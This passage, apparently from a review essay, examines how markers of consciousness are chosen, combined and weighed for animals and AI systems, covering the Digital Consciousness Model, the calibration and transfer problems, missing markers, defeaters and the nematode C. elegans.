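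A verdict based on a system's design can miss processes that the system develops during training. As Palminteri and Wu summarise it, the 2023 report judged that language models were not conscious because they did not explicitly carry out the processes that the theories call for. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found a workspace-like arrangement in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had developed during training and was not part of the model's design. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained model as well as its design. Because the training did not explicitly promote a workspace, this finding is also harder to dismiss as something the model was trained to show than a fluent conversation would be.

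More laboratories are now doing this kind of research. According to the 2026 survey *the state of ai consciousness research*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ people to work on AI consciousness, and specialist organisations such as Eleos AI have formed.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, turn a long list of indicators into probabilities. Their model includes 13 views of consciousness, which they call stances. Some are scientific theories, such as workspace theory, and others are looser ideas, such as the view that a being is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person.

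The model has 206 indicators, from being made of carbon-based molecules to doing well on a test of visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence or attention, and each stance treats some of the features as evidence for or against consciousness. Two quantities describe how a feature bears on consciousness:

support = P(feature, if conscious) ÷ P(feature, if not conscious)

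demandingness = P(no feature, if not conscious) ÷ P(feature, if not conscious)

Support is a likelihood ratio, and demandingness measures how rare the feature is among unconscious systems. The researchers choose a verbal grade for each and convert it to a number, with 1.5 for weak, 3 for moderate, 8 for strong and 50 for overwhelming. After some adjustments, a feature with strong support that is also strongly demanding has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 if present and 0.3 if absent. If it has strong support but is strongly undemanding, the ratios are about 1.1 and 0.14. Finding such a feature is weak evidence of consciousness, but its absence is strong evidence against it, as with blood flow to the brain in hospital patients.

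Sixteen experts judged how likely it was that language models from 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had the indicators, though only six answered every question. Two experts did the same for chickens. Shiller and colleagues supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and replied with stock questions. In each run, a computer randomly marks each indicator as present or absent according to the experts' probabilities, then calculates a probability of consciousness from the results. Shiller and colleagues repeat this hundreds of times for each stance. Every system starts with the same prior of one in six.

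| System | Probability of consciousness | Range across stances | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60–0.96 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.20–0.82 | 4.6 |
| Language models from 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.57 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | up to 0.03 | 0.05 |

*Medians from Shiller and colleagues, with equal weight for all stances. The ratio for ELIZA fits a probability of 0.01; a probability of 0.006 would give about 0.03.*

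Thirteen consciousness experts rated how plausible the stances were, and weighting the stances by those ratings hardly changed the results. The evidence counts against consciousness in the 2024 language models, but only weakly. A likelihood ratio of 0.43 would lower a probability of 0.5 to about 0.3.

The results vary greatly between stances. The language models gained on four of them, most on the one that ties consciousness to cognitive complexity, and did worst on those that emphasise electromagnetic fields or resemblance to living things. Chickens showed nearly the opposite pattern, scoring best on stances that emphasise having a body and biological similarity. Much of the disagreement about whether chickens or chatbots are better candidates for consciousness therefore comes from disagreement about which resemblances matter.

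Shiller and colleagues caution against concluding that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious, because that figure depends on an arbitrary prior. They put more trust in the order of the four systems, which was the same under every prior they tried, and in the direction of the evidence, which was almost always the same. Even the likelihood ratios depend on the prior, because the model updates each stance's probability on the evidence before averaging them. With a prior of 0.5, the model gives humans a 0.95 probability of being conscious, which corresponds to a ratio of 19 instead of 28.

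Other simplifications may distort the results more. The model treats most indicators as independent once the feature above them is known, although many AI abilities have a common cause. Shiller and colleagues compare this with Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check a story in the first. They hope that grouping related indicators under shared features limits double counting. Some indicators also depend on the experts' philosophical views. One is whether a system consistently prefers certain activities, and an expert who thinks machines cannot have preferences will judge it absent whatever the machine does.

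The model's plausible results for humans and ELIZA are only mild support for it, because people and a 1960s keyword program differ in so many ways that almost any list of indicators would separate them. Chickens and modern language models are a harder test, but nobody knows the right answer for them. The data are also old for the field, because they exclude reasoning models and AI agents. *The Economist* used an updated version of the model in August 2026.

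### Calibration and transfer

Adjusting the model cannot provide known cases of conscious and unconscious machines. Koch (2026) divides this difficulty into two problems in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*.

Calibration is the match between probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days forecast to have a 30 per cent chance of rain. To check an estimate of the probability that an artificial system with a given indicator is conscious, researchers would need a group of systems with that indicator in which they could count the conscious ones. No such group exists. The outputs of the Digital Consciousness Model may follow correctly from its inputs, but no observation can show that 8 per cent of the systems given a probability of 0.08 are conscious.

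Koch grants that scientists can sometimes manage without a gold standard, as Michel argues, by comparing several methods they partly trust. But to test such methods on machines, they would need machines already known to be conscious, or a generally accepted contrast between conscious and unconscious ones, and they have neither. The probabilities assigned to machine consciousness are therefore opinions built on explicit assumptions, not measured frequencies. That doesn't make them irrational, since a careful person can hold an opinion that nobody can check.

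Researchers therefore borrow their evidence from living things. If *C*ᵦ and *I*ᵦ stand for consciousness and the indicator in biological systems, the inference is:

P(*C*ᵦ | *I*ᵦ) ⇒ P(*C*ₐ | *I*ₐ)

Transferring a marker to artificial systems requires a bridge assumption that it remains evidence of consciousness in those systems. Even perfect knowledge of people, infants and animals would not establish this. Suppose an ability occurs in 60 per cent of conscious animals and 10 per cent of unconscious ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If 60 per cent of conscious machines also have the ability, but training gives it to 60 per cent of unconscious machines too, the ratio among machines is 1. The ability would then be no evidence of consciousness in a machine, even though the animal figures were correct.

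Computational functionalism can justify extending markers to machines, but only if the machine shares the organisation that matters in living things. An indicator might detect only a rough counterpart, such as a store that many processes can read but that works quite differently from a brain's workspace. The objection is that biological evidence alone cannot justify the transfer. Koch does not think that a difference in material rules it out.

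Koch proposes testing the inference from humans to other systems in parts, by comparing systems that differ in what they are made of, how their parts affect one another, and how their activity unfolds in time. These properties are not independent, but researchers can keep some features of a system fixed while varying others. Brett Kagan and colleagues have connected living cortical neurons in a dish to a simulated game, and other researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fly's brain in enough detail to constrain a computer model of it. Chips that imitate neurons would be another intermediate case.

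Researchers could check whether several indicators still agree, and still respond in the same way to an intervention, as they replace biological properties with artificial ones. If two indicators that agree in animals stopped agreeing once the cells were electronic, there would be less reason to trust either of them in a computer. Continued agreement would give some support for using them there. But nobody knows whether neurons in a dish are conscious either, so even perfect agreement could not show that the indicators still track experience.

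## What the presence and the absence of markers show

Few researchers would judge whether a patient, a crab or a machine is conscious from a single marker. They test for several and usually find only some, so they need to know how to combine the results and how much a missing marker counts against consciousness.

### Combining markers

In an earlier example with invented numbers, finding a marker with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 raised the probability that an animal was conscious from 0.30 to 0.72. A researcher who tests the same animal for three markers with the same sensitivity and specificity can multiply their likelihood ratios if the markers are independent.

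| Result | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| All three present | 216 | 0.99 |
| Two present, one absent | 16 | 0.87 |
| One present, two absent | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| All three absent | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Markers are independent in this sense if conscious animals that have one marker are no more likely than other conscious animals to have the next, and the same is true of unconscious animals. If the three tests all measure the same thing, an animal that passes one will pass them all, and the probability stays at 0.72. Most real markers fall between these two cases. Suppose half the unconscious animals with the first marker also had the second, while the proportion among conscious animals stayed at 0.6. Finding the second marker would then raise the probability only from 0.72 to 0.76.

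The eight criteria for pain in animals overlap a great deal, as Irvine (2022) shows in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*. The first three, on nociceptors and the brain regions they connect to, are met together. Animals with nociceptors also seem always to have a built-in system for damping them down, so painkillers can be expected to change their behaviour. Tests of whether an injured animal values a painkiller mostly measure learning and trade-offs, which are separate criteria. Irvine gives the most weight to trade-offs between harm and reward and thinks only learning and the flexible protection of wounds add much independent evidence, so meeting all eight criteria would amount to about three pieces of evidence.

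Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, accept that the criteria overlap but keep the long list because scientists have studied few invertebrates thoroughly, and a longer list makes it more likely that someone has tested a given species for at least one criterion. They also decline to give the criteria numerical weights, because researchers disagree about which matter most. These are good reasons for sorting the evidence under eight criteria, but not for measuring its strength by the number of criteria met.

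Other critics objected that the criteria are linked to feeling only in humans. Crump and colleagues answer that an unconscious animal might have evolved its own mechanism for any one of the abilities, but is much less likely to have done so for all of them. This reply works against separate doubts about each marker, but not against a single doubt about all of them. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that, in this group of animals, the markers have nothing to do with consciousness, and unconscious animals have each of them as often as conscious ones do. Finding one marker then raises the probability that the animals are conscious from 0.30 to 0.51. Finding three raises it to 0.59, where it would stay even if a hundred more were found.

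Dawkins argues in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines* that many complex human behaviours occur without sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain, and that a simple machine could easily meet all eight criteria. Crump and colleagues reply that they have found no evidence of people unconsciously weighing a risk of injury against a reward, or unconsciously directing flexible care to a wound. That would be reassuring if researchers had looked hard for such cases, but Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, say it is unclear whether anyone has investigated whether consciousness helps people make trade-offs. One obstacle is that researchers have no reliable way to distinguish conscious feelings from unconscious states that drive behaviour in the same way.

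### What a missing marker shows

Researchers have not tested most species for most markers. The philosopher Walter Veit warns against mistaking this for evidence that the markers are absent, and everyone in the debate agrees. The disagreement is about animals that have failed careful tests.

On what Branding calls the symmetry view, an animal without the markers is probably not conscious. Crump, Birch and their colleagues took this position in their 2022 review of crabs and their relatives, and Veit expects that thorough studies could settle whether insects are conscious. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt concluded that roundworms and flatworms are not conscious, partly because the worms did not seem to make trade-offs or give themselves painkillers. On the asymmetry view, markers can show that an animal is conscious, but their absence shows nothing. Branding attributes this view to Jesse Prinz,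 Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Kristin Andrews.

Branding traces the disagreement to how people choose markers. Some derive them from a theory of human consciousness. If other animals could be conscious by other means, the theory does not apply to an animal that lacks the human mechanism, so we can't conclude from it whether that animal is conscious. People who reject that possibility can conclude that the animal is not conscious. Brian Key, for example, argues that fish feel no pain because they lack the brain structures responsible for pain in humans.

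Other researchers start from features that make people see a mind in someone else, such as facial expressions, and then add features that tend to accompany them. This is like training a program to recognise flowers using only pictures of yellow daffodils, which may lead it to reject a purple pansy. If people's sense of other minds evolved to help them deal with other primates, the starting sample will be biased against animals such as spiders and whales.

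Markers chosen for their function fit the symmetry view best. If consciousness does a particular job, such as bringing information together for flexible decisions, an animal that cannot do that job probably lacks consciousness. Branding objects that nobody has shown that consciousness has the same function everywhere. Keratin forms scales and claws in reptiles but also hooves and fur in mammals, and a biologist who had studied only reptiles would get its general function wrong. Branding concludes that none of the three approaches can currently rule consciousness out.

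This is a convincing account of why people disagree, but the claim that absence shows nothing cannot be literally true if presence shows something. The probability of consciousness that a researcher assigns before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. If a pass would raise the probability, a failure must lower it. Branding makes a similar point about Andrews's comparison of markers with COVID tests, since a negative COVID test does make infection less likely. He prefers the comparison with a metal detector, which finds gold but misses titanium. But a silent metal detector also makes buried metal a little less likely, because it rules out the metals it can detect.

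A marker's absence may lower the probability of consciousness only slightly. If 300 of 1,000 animals are conscious, a marker with a sensitivity of 0.1 and a specificity of 0.99 will be present in 30 of the conscious animals and 7 of the others. Finding it raises the probability that an animal is conscious from 0.30 to 0.81 (30 of 37), while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 0.28 (270 of 963). For markers like this one, the asymmetry view is nearly right. *Everything and nothing is conscious*, a 2026 paper on default assumptions, also allows that a marker's presence may raise confidence more than its absence lowers it.

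Small falls can add up, and ten independent failures on markers of this quality would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.14. But if some animals were conscious in a way that no marker derived from humans could detect, they would fail every test, so the failures would not be independent. If half of all conscious animals were like this, no number of failures could lower the probability below 0.18. If only one in ten were, the limit would be 0.04. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how common such hidden forms of consciousness are, which tests that use human markers cannot measure.

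### Defeaters

A researcher can also find a marker and then learn something that undermines it as evidence. The philosopher Michael Tye infers the same cause from the same effect. If pain causes a behaviour in people and an animal behaves the same way, we may infer that pain causes it in the animal too, unless we have a defeater. A defeater is a reason to think that something incompatible with the pain explanation causes the animal's behaviour. In Tye's imaginary case, Bob behaves like anyone else throughout his life, but after his death people discover that he had no brain.

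Tye needs the exception, as Birch points out, because learned avoidance occurs even in a rat's disconnected spinal cord. But it is hard to decide what counts as a defeater. Tye denies that lacking a cortex is one, and relies on children born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers say they recognise people and respond to them emotionally. But these children have varying amounts of cortex left. If their behaviour proved that people can be conscious without a cortex, it would support a theory of consciousness centred on the brainstem, and Tye would no longer need a method that avoids theories. If it does not, Tye has not shown that lacking a cortex is harmless to the inference. Insects are an even harder case for him, because their brains differ much more from ours.

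Andrews similarly objects to treating the lack of a central nervous system as a sign of unconsciousness. Anyone who does so assumes that consciousness is for binding and broadcasting signals, and that only a central nervous system can do this.

Birch's criticism applies most clearly to defeaters that are supposed to be evidence against consciousness, such as the lack of a cortex. Other defeaters, such as a chatbot's training on human text, only cancel the evidence from a marker and return the probability to its starting value (from 0.72 to 0.30 in the earlier example). People can recognise this kind of defeater from how engineers built the system, without knowing what consciousness requires.

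### The worm that passes the tests

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, has several of the proposed markers of pain, though many people presume it is not conscious. *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain* (Irvine, 2020) lists some of these markers. The worms produce their own opioids, and morphine makes them less likely to avoid harmful heat. Harmful stimuli trigger a physiological stress response. The worms can also learn to avoid a smell that has accompanied acid, and they remember it for up to 24 hours in a life of two or three weeks. Whether they cross a strip of harmful copper ions to reach an attractive smell depends on the strength of each.

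Andrews argues that these findings leave researchers with three options, which *New paper in Mind & Language*, a summary of a 2024 article, sets out:

1. Accept that the worms are conscious.
2. Reject the particular markers that the worms have.
3. Reject the marker method as a way of finding out which animals are conscious.

Andrews takes the third option. Kaufmann (2024) explains the reasoning in *All animals are conscious in their own way*. Researchers begin with initial markers that people accept before doing any science, such as language and emotional expression. They then discover derived markers, such as behaviours or features of the nervous system that occur with the initial ones. As the list of derived markers grows, more animals have at least one. Confidence that an animal is conscious can therefore rise but not fall, and the apparent progress is an illusion. The abstract of *All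 Animals are Conscious* says that the approach "all but guarantees a positive answer" for any animal, including sponges, which have no neurons.

If researchers use markers properly, their confidence that an animal is conscious can fall as well as rise, because a test that could raise it must also be able to lower it. But Andrews may be right about how people use markers in practice. If researchers test an unconscious sponge for 20 independent markers, each found in 5 per cent of unconscious animals, there is a 64 per cent chance that it has at least one. If they publish only the positive results, almost any animal will eventually look like a candidate for consciousness.

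Researchers can correct this bias by reporting failures too. According to Irvine's 2022 paper, the worm meets three of the eight criteria, which would count as substantial evidence on the usual scale. But the paper also finds that the worm fails others, including the central one of having brain regions that combine the senses. Meghan Barrett adds that this failure is evidence that the worm lacks such regions, not a gap in the research, because scientists have mapped the worm's entire nervous system. That conclusion still depends on what counts as combining the senses, since some of the worm's neurons receive signals from more than one kind of sensory cell.

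Irvine's earlier paper takes the second option. Irvine assumes that the worm feels nothing, while admitting that this may beg the question, and uses this assumption to find out which markers are too easy to satisfy.

| Proposed marker | What the worm does | A more convincing sign |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting avoidance | Moves away from a smell linked to acid | Learning where harm occurs, as goldfish do in a tank |
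| Trade-offs | Crosses copper when the smell is strong enough | Weighing many kinds of information, as hermit crabs do when they inspect shells |
| Response to painkillers | Avoids heat less after morphine | None, since nearly any animal with nociceptors will respond |

Irvine also explains how poor markers get onto the lists. Scientists judge how much pain a laboratory rat is in from the shape of its eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. They already accept that rats feel pain, so they can use this grimace to tell when. But the grimace is like a reflex, so finding one in an unfamiliar species would be poor evidence that the species can feel pain at all.

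Crump and colleagues note that Andrews and Irvine reacted to the same worm in opposite ways. They treat their grading scale as a rule of thumb, and they accept the criteria the worm fails, which Irvine points to, as a legitimate reason to depart from it. The two reactions can be compared using probability, because finding a marker in a worm should change a researcher's estimate of both how likely the worm is to be conscious and how reliable the marker is.

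Suppose a researcher thinks that 90 per cent of conscious animals make trade-offs, and is unsure how many unconscious animals do. The researcher thinks it equally likely that 5 per cent do, which would make trade-offs a good marker, or that 60 per cent do, which would make them a poor one. The researcher then discovers that the worm makes trade-offs.

| Probability that the worm is conscious, before | Probability that the worm is conscious, after | Probability that the marker is good, before | Probability that the marker is good, after |
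|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

A researcher who began by doubting that the worm was conscious mostly loses confidence in the marker, as Irvine does, while one who began with an open mind mostly becomes more confident that the worm is conscious. Both are reasoning correctly, and both change their minds a little about the marker and a little about the worm. Andrews's criticism still holds in a weaker form, because the result depends heavily on a starting probability that the marker method does not supply.

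Brown and Birch would keep trade-offs as a marker but look at the mechanism behind them. They argue that it would be wrong to drop a test just because the worm passes it, since nobody can rule out that the worm is conscious. In many of the worm's decisions, one or two pairs of neurons detect each stimulus, and their signals push the worm to go forwards, turn or reverse. In some cases three neurons are enough. Hunger makes the worm bolder by suppressing a feedback loop that would otherwise strengthen the warning signal. Nothing in this circuit seems to represent the food itself or the worm's surroundings.

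The bees' behaviour is more elaborate because they chose between the hot and cool feeders using what they had learned. In a small follow-up, ten bees showed the same pattern of choices when the feeders were empty. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that would make them evidence of sentience, while those in nematodes have none.

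Looking at mechanisms is better than counting behaviours, but it faces the same objection that Birch raised against Tye. A complete account of the neurons behind a human decision would also explain the decision without mentioning experience, so the simplicity of the worm's circuit does not by itself show that the worm feels nothing. Brown and Birch also have to make the plausible but theoretical assumption that representing the world matters for consciousness.

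The refined marker may not exclude the worm for long. Brown and Birch mention signs that the worm can learn about places, the ability Irvine proposed as a dividing line. If researchers tighten the marker whenever a worm satisfies it, nothing a worm could do would ever count as evidence that it is conscious. They could prevent this by choosing the stricter marker before testing worms, preferably based on what people can and cannot do without awareness.

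### Assuming that every animal is conscious

Andrews thinks that we need a secure theory of consciousness to determine which animals are conscious, and that researchers will reach one sooner by assuming that all animals are. The traditional null hypothesis, which researchers keep until the data count strongly against it, is that animals lack consciousness. Andrews would reverse it. Researchers would then ask how animals are conscious instead of which ones are. They might ask, for example, how finely an animal perceives things or whether its experience is continuous over time.

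The argument for the new assumption is practical. As Kaufmann describes it, the assumption would remove a bias that holds back research and let scientists learn about consciousness from simple animals, whose workings are easier to see. Andrews expects the resulting theory to provide reliable tests for consciousness in animals and AI. According to Branding, Andrews also thinks a mature theory could rule out consciousness in some cases, so the assumption is meant to be temporary.

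Kaufmann prefers a compromise by Leonard Dung and Albert Newen, who ask both questions at once. They describe each species on ten dimensions and distinguish strong indicators of consciousness from weak ones, which count only when there are several of them or when the behaviour is pronounced. But their approach also shows why Andrews still needs markers. Dung and Newen would measure one dimension with tests such as discrimination learning and trade-offs, and worms make simple trade-offs. If worms feel nothing, researchers who assumed otherwise would produce a detailed profile of experiences that do not exist, and their results would not reveal the mistake.

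Assuming that all animals are conscious also removes the contrast between conscious and unconscious species, which a theory would need to explain. Andrews could reply that contrasts within one animal remain, for instance between waking and anaesthesia. These might be enough to build a theory, though identifying them requires markers that show when the animal has lost consciousness.

*Everything and nothing is conscious* questions why the assumption should cover animals in particular. It includes sponges but leaves out plants and robots, and a researcher could just as well assume consciousness in all living things, everything with a nervous system, everything with complex cognition, or everything that exists. The paper also distinguishes the hypothesis that best fits the evidence from the working hypothesis that best drives research. Andrews could be right that assuming all animals are conscious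 best drives research, even if many animals are unlikely to be conscious. But other people might mistake a useful assumption for a finding.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024 makes no such assumption. Beyond mammals and birds, its signatories see "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, according to the text reproduced in *Scientists call for reexamination of animal consciousness* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024).

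The declaration gives no number for a realistic possibility, but the phrase seems to cover probabilities well below a half. An animal whose probability of being conscious falls from 0.30 to 0.28 after it fails a test would presumably still qualify. This suits a method in which failing a test is often only weak evidence against consciousness, and it allows precautions before the question is settled. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* similarly holds that evidence from markers can make sentience in a group of animals more or less plausible without removing the uncertainty, and recommends precautions once that evidence is strong enough.

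### Many markers and no general theory

Andrews would wait for a theory before deciding which animals are conscious, but Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, thinks that such a theory will never come. A general theory would have to identify features that all conscious systems have and no unconscious system has, anywhere and at any time. Ludwig doubts that any theory could do this, because consciousness takes too many forms. Even in one person, smelling petrol, planning a holiday and feeling severely depressed have little in common.

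Ludwig offers counterexamples to each of the main theories. Infants show signs of experiencing colour although, on Ned Block's account, their colour perception is neither globally broadcast nor monitored by the infant's own mind. This counts against workspace and higher-order theories. Integrated information theory holds that everything a person experiences at one time forms a single whole. But people who repeat random syllables aloud while searching a picture do both consciously, and the two activities interfere with each other instead of forming one whole. People who watch fast-moving objects also sometimes see the colours as separate from the objects.

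Ludwig thinks combining the theories would not help, because it would produce a list of alternatives, such as a workspace or self-monitoring, that researchers would have to keep extending and that would not support general laws. He proposes that researchers instead collect many markers, each unique to conscious processing within a limited range. For instance, combining visual information over more than a tenth of a second might be a marker in typical adults, even though the brain can combine some information unconsciously. No marker would be necessary for consciousness, so the absence of any one would prove little.

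The argument is strongest against the hope that one existing theory will soon displace the others. Its standard is less convincing, because scientists seldom expect a theory to hold for every possible case before they accept it. The counterexamples can also be disputed, since a supporter of the workspace theory can deny that infants' responses to colour are signs of experience, and Ludwig needs to trust one marker to use it against the theory. The claim that consciousness has indefinitely many physical forms also assumes that we already know a good deal about which systems are conscious.

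Markers with a limited range also leave out the animals that researchers most want to know about. A marker that is reliable in adult humans might give no guidance about a worm. According to *Consciousness at sea*, starting from a finished theory also has risks. A demanding theory can exclude animals by definition, and integrated information theory can include them before anyone has gathered evidence.

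Birch's facilitation hypothesis is a compromise, since it claims only that conscious perception helps with a cluster of abilities. Ludwig's pluralism allows such claims as long as researchers do not expect them to hold everywhere. But to decide whether the nematode is conscious or its markers are poor evidence of consciousness, researchers need at least one claim about consciousness that holds for both people and worms.
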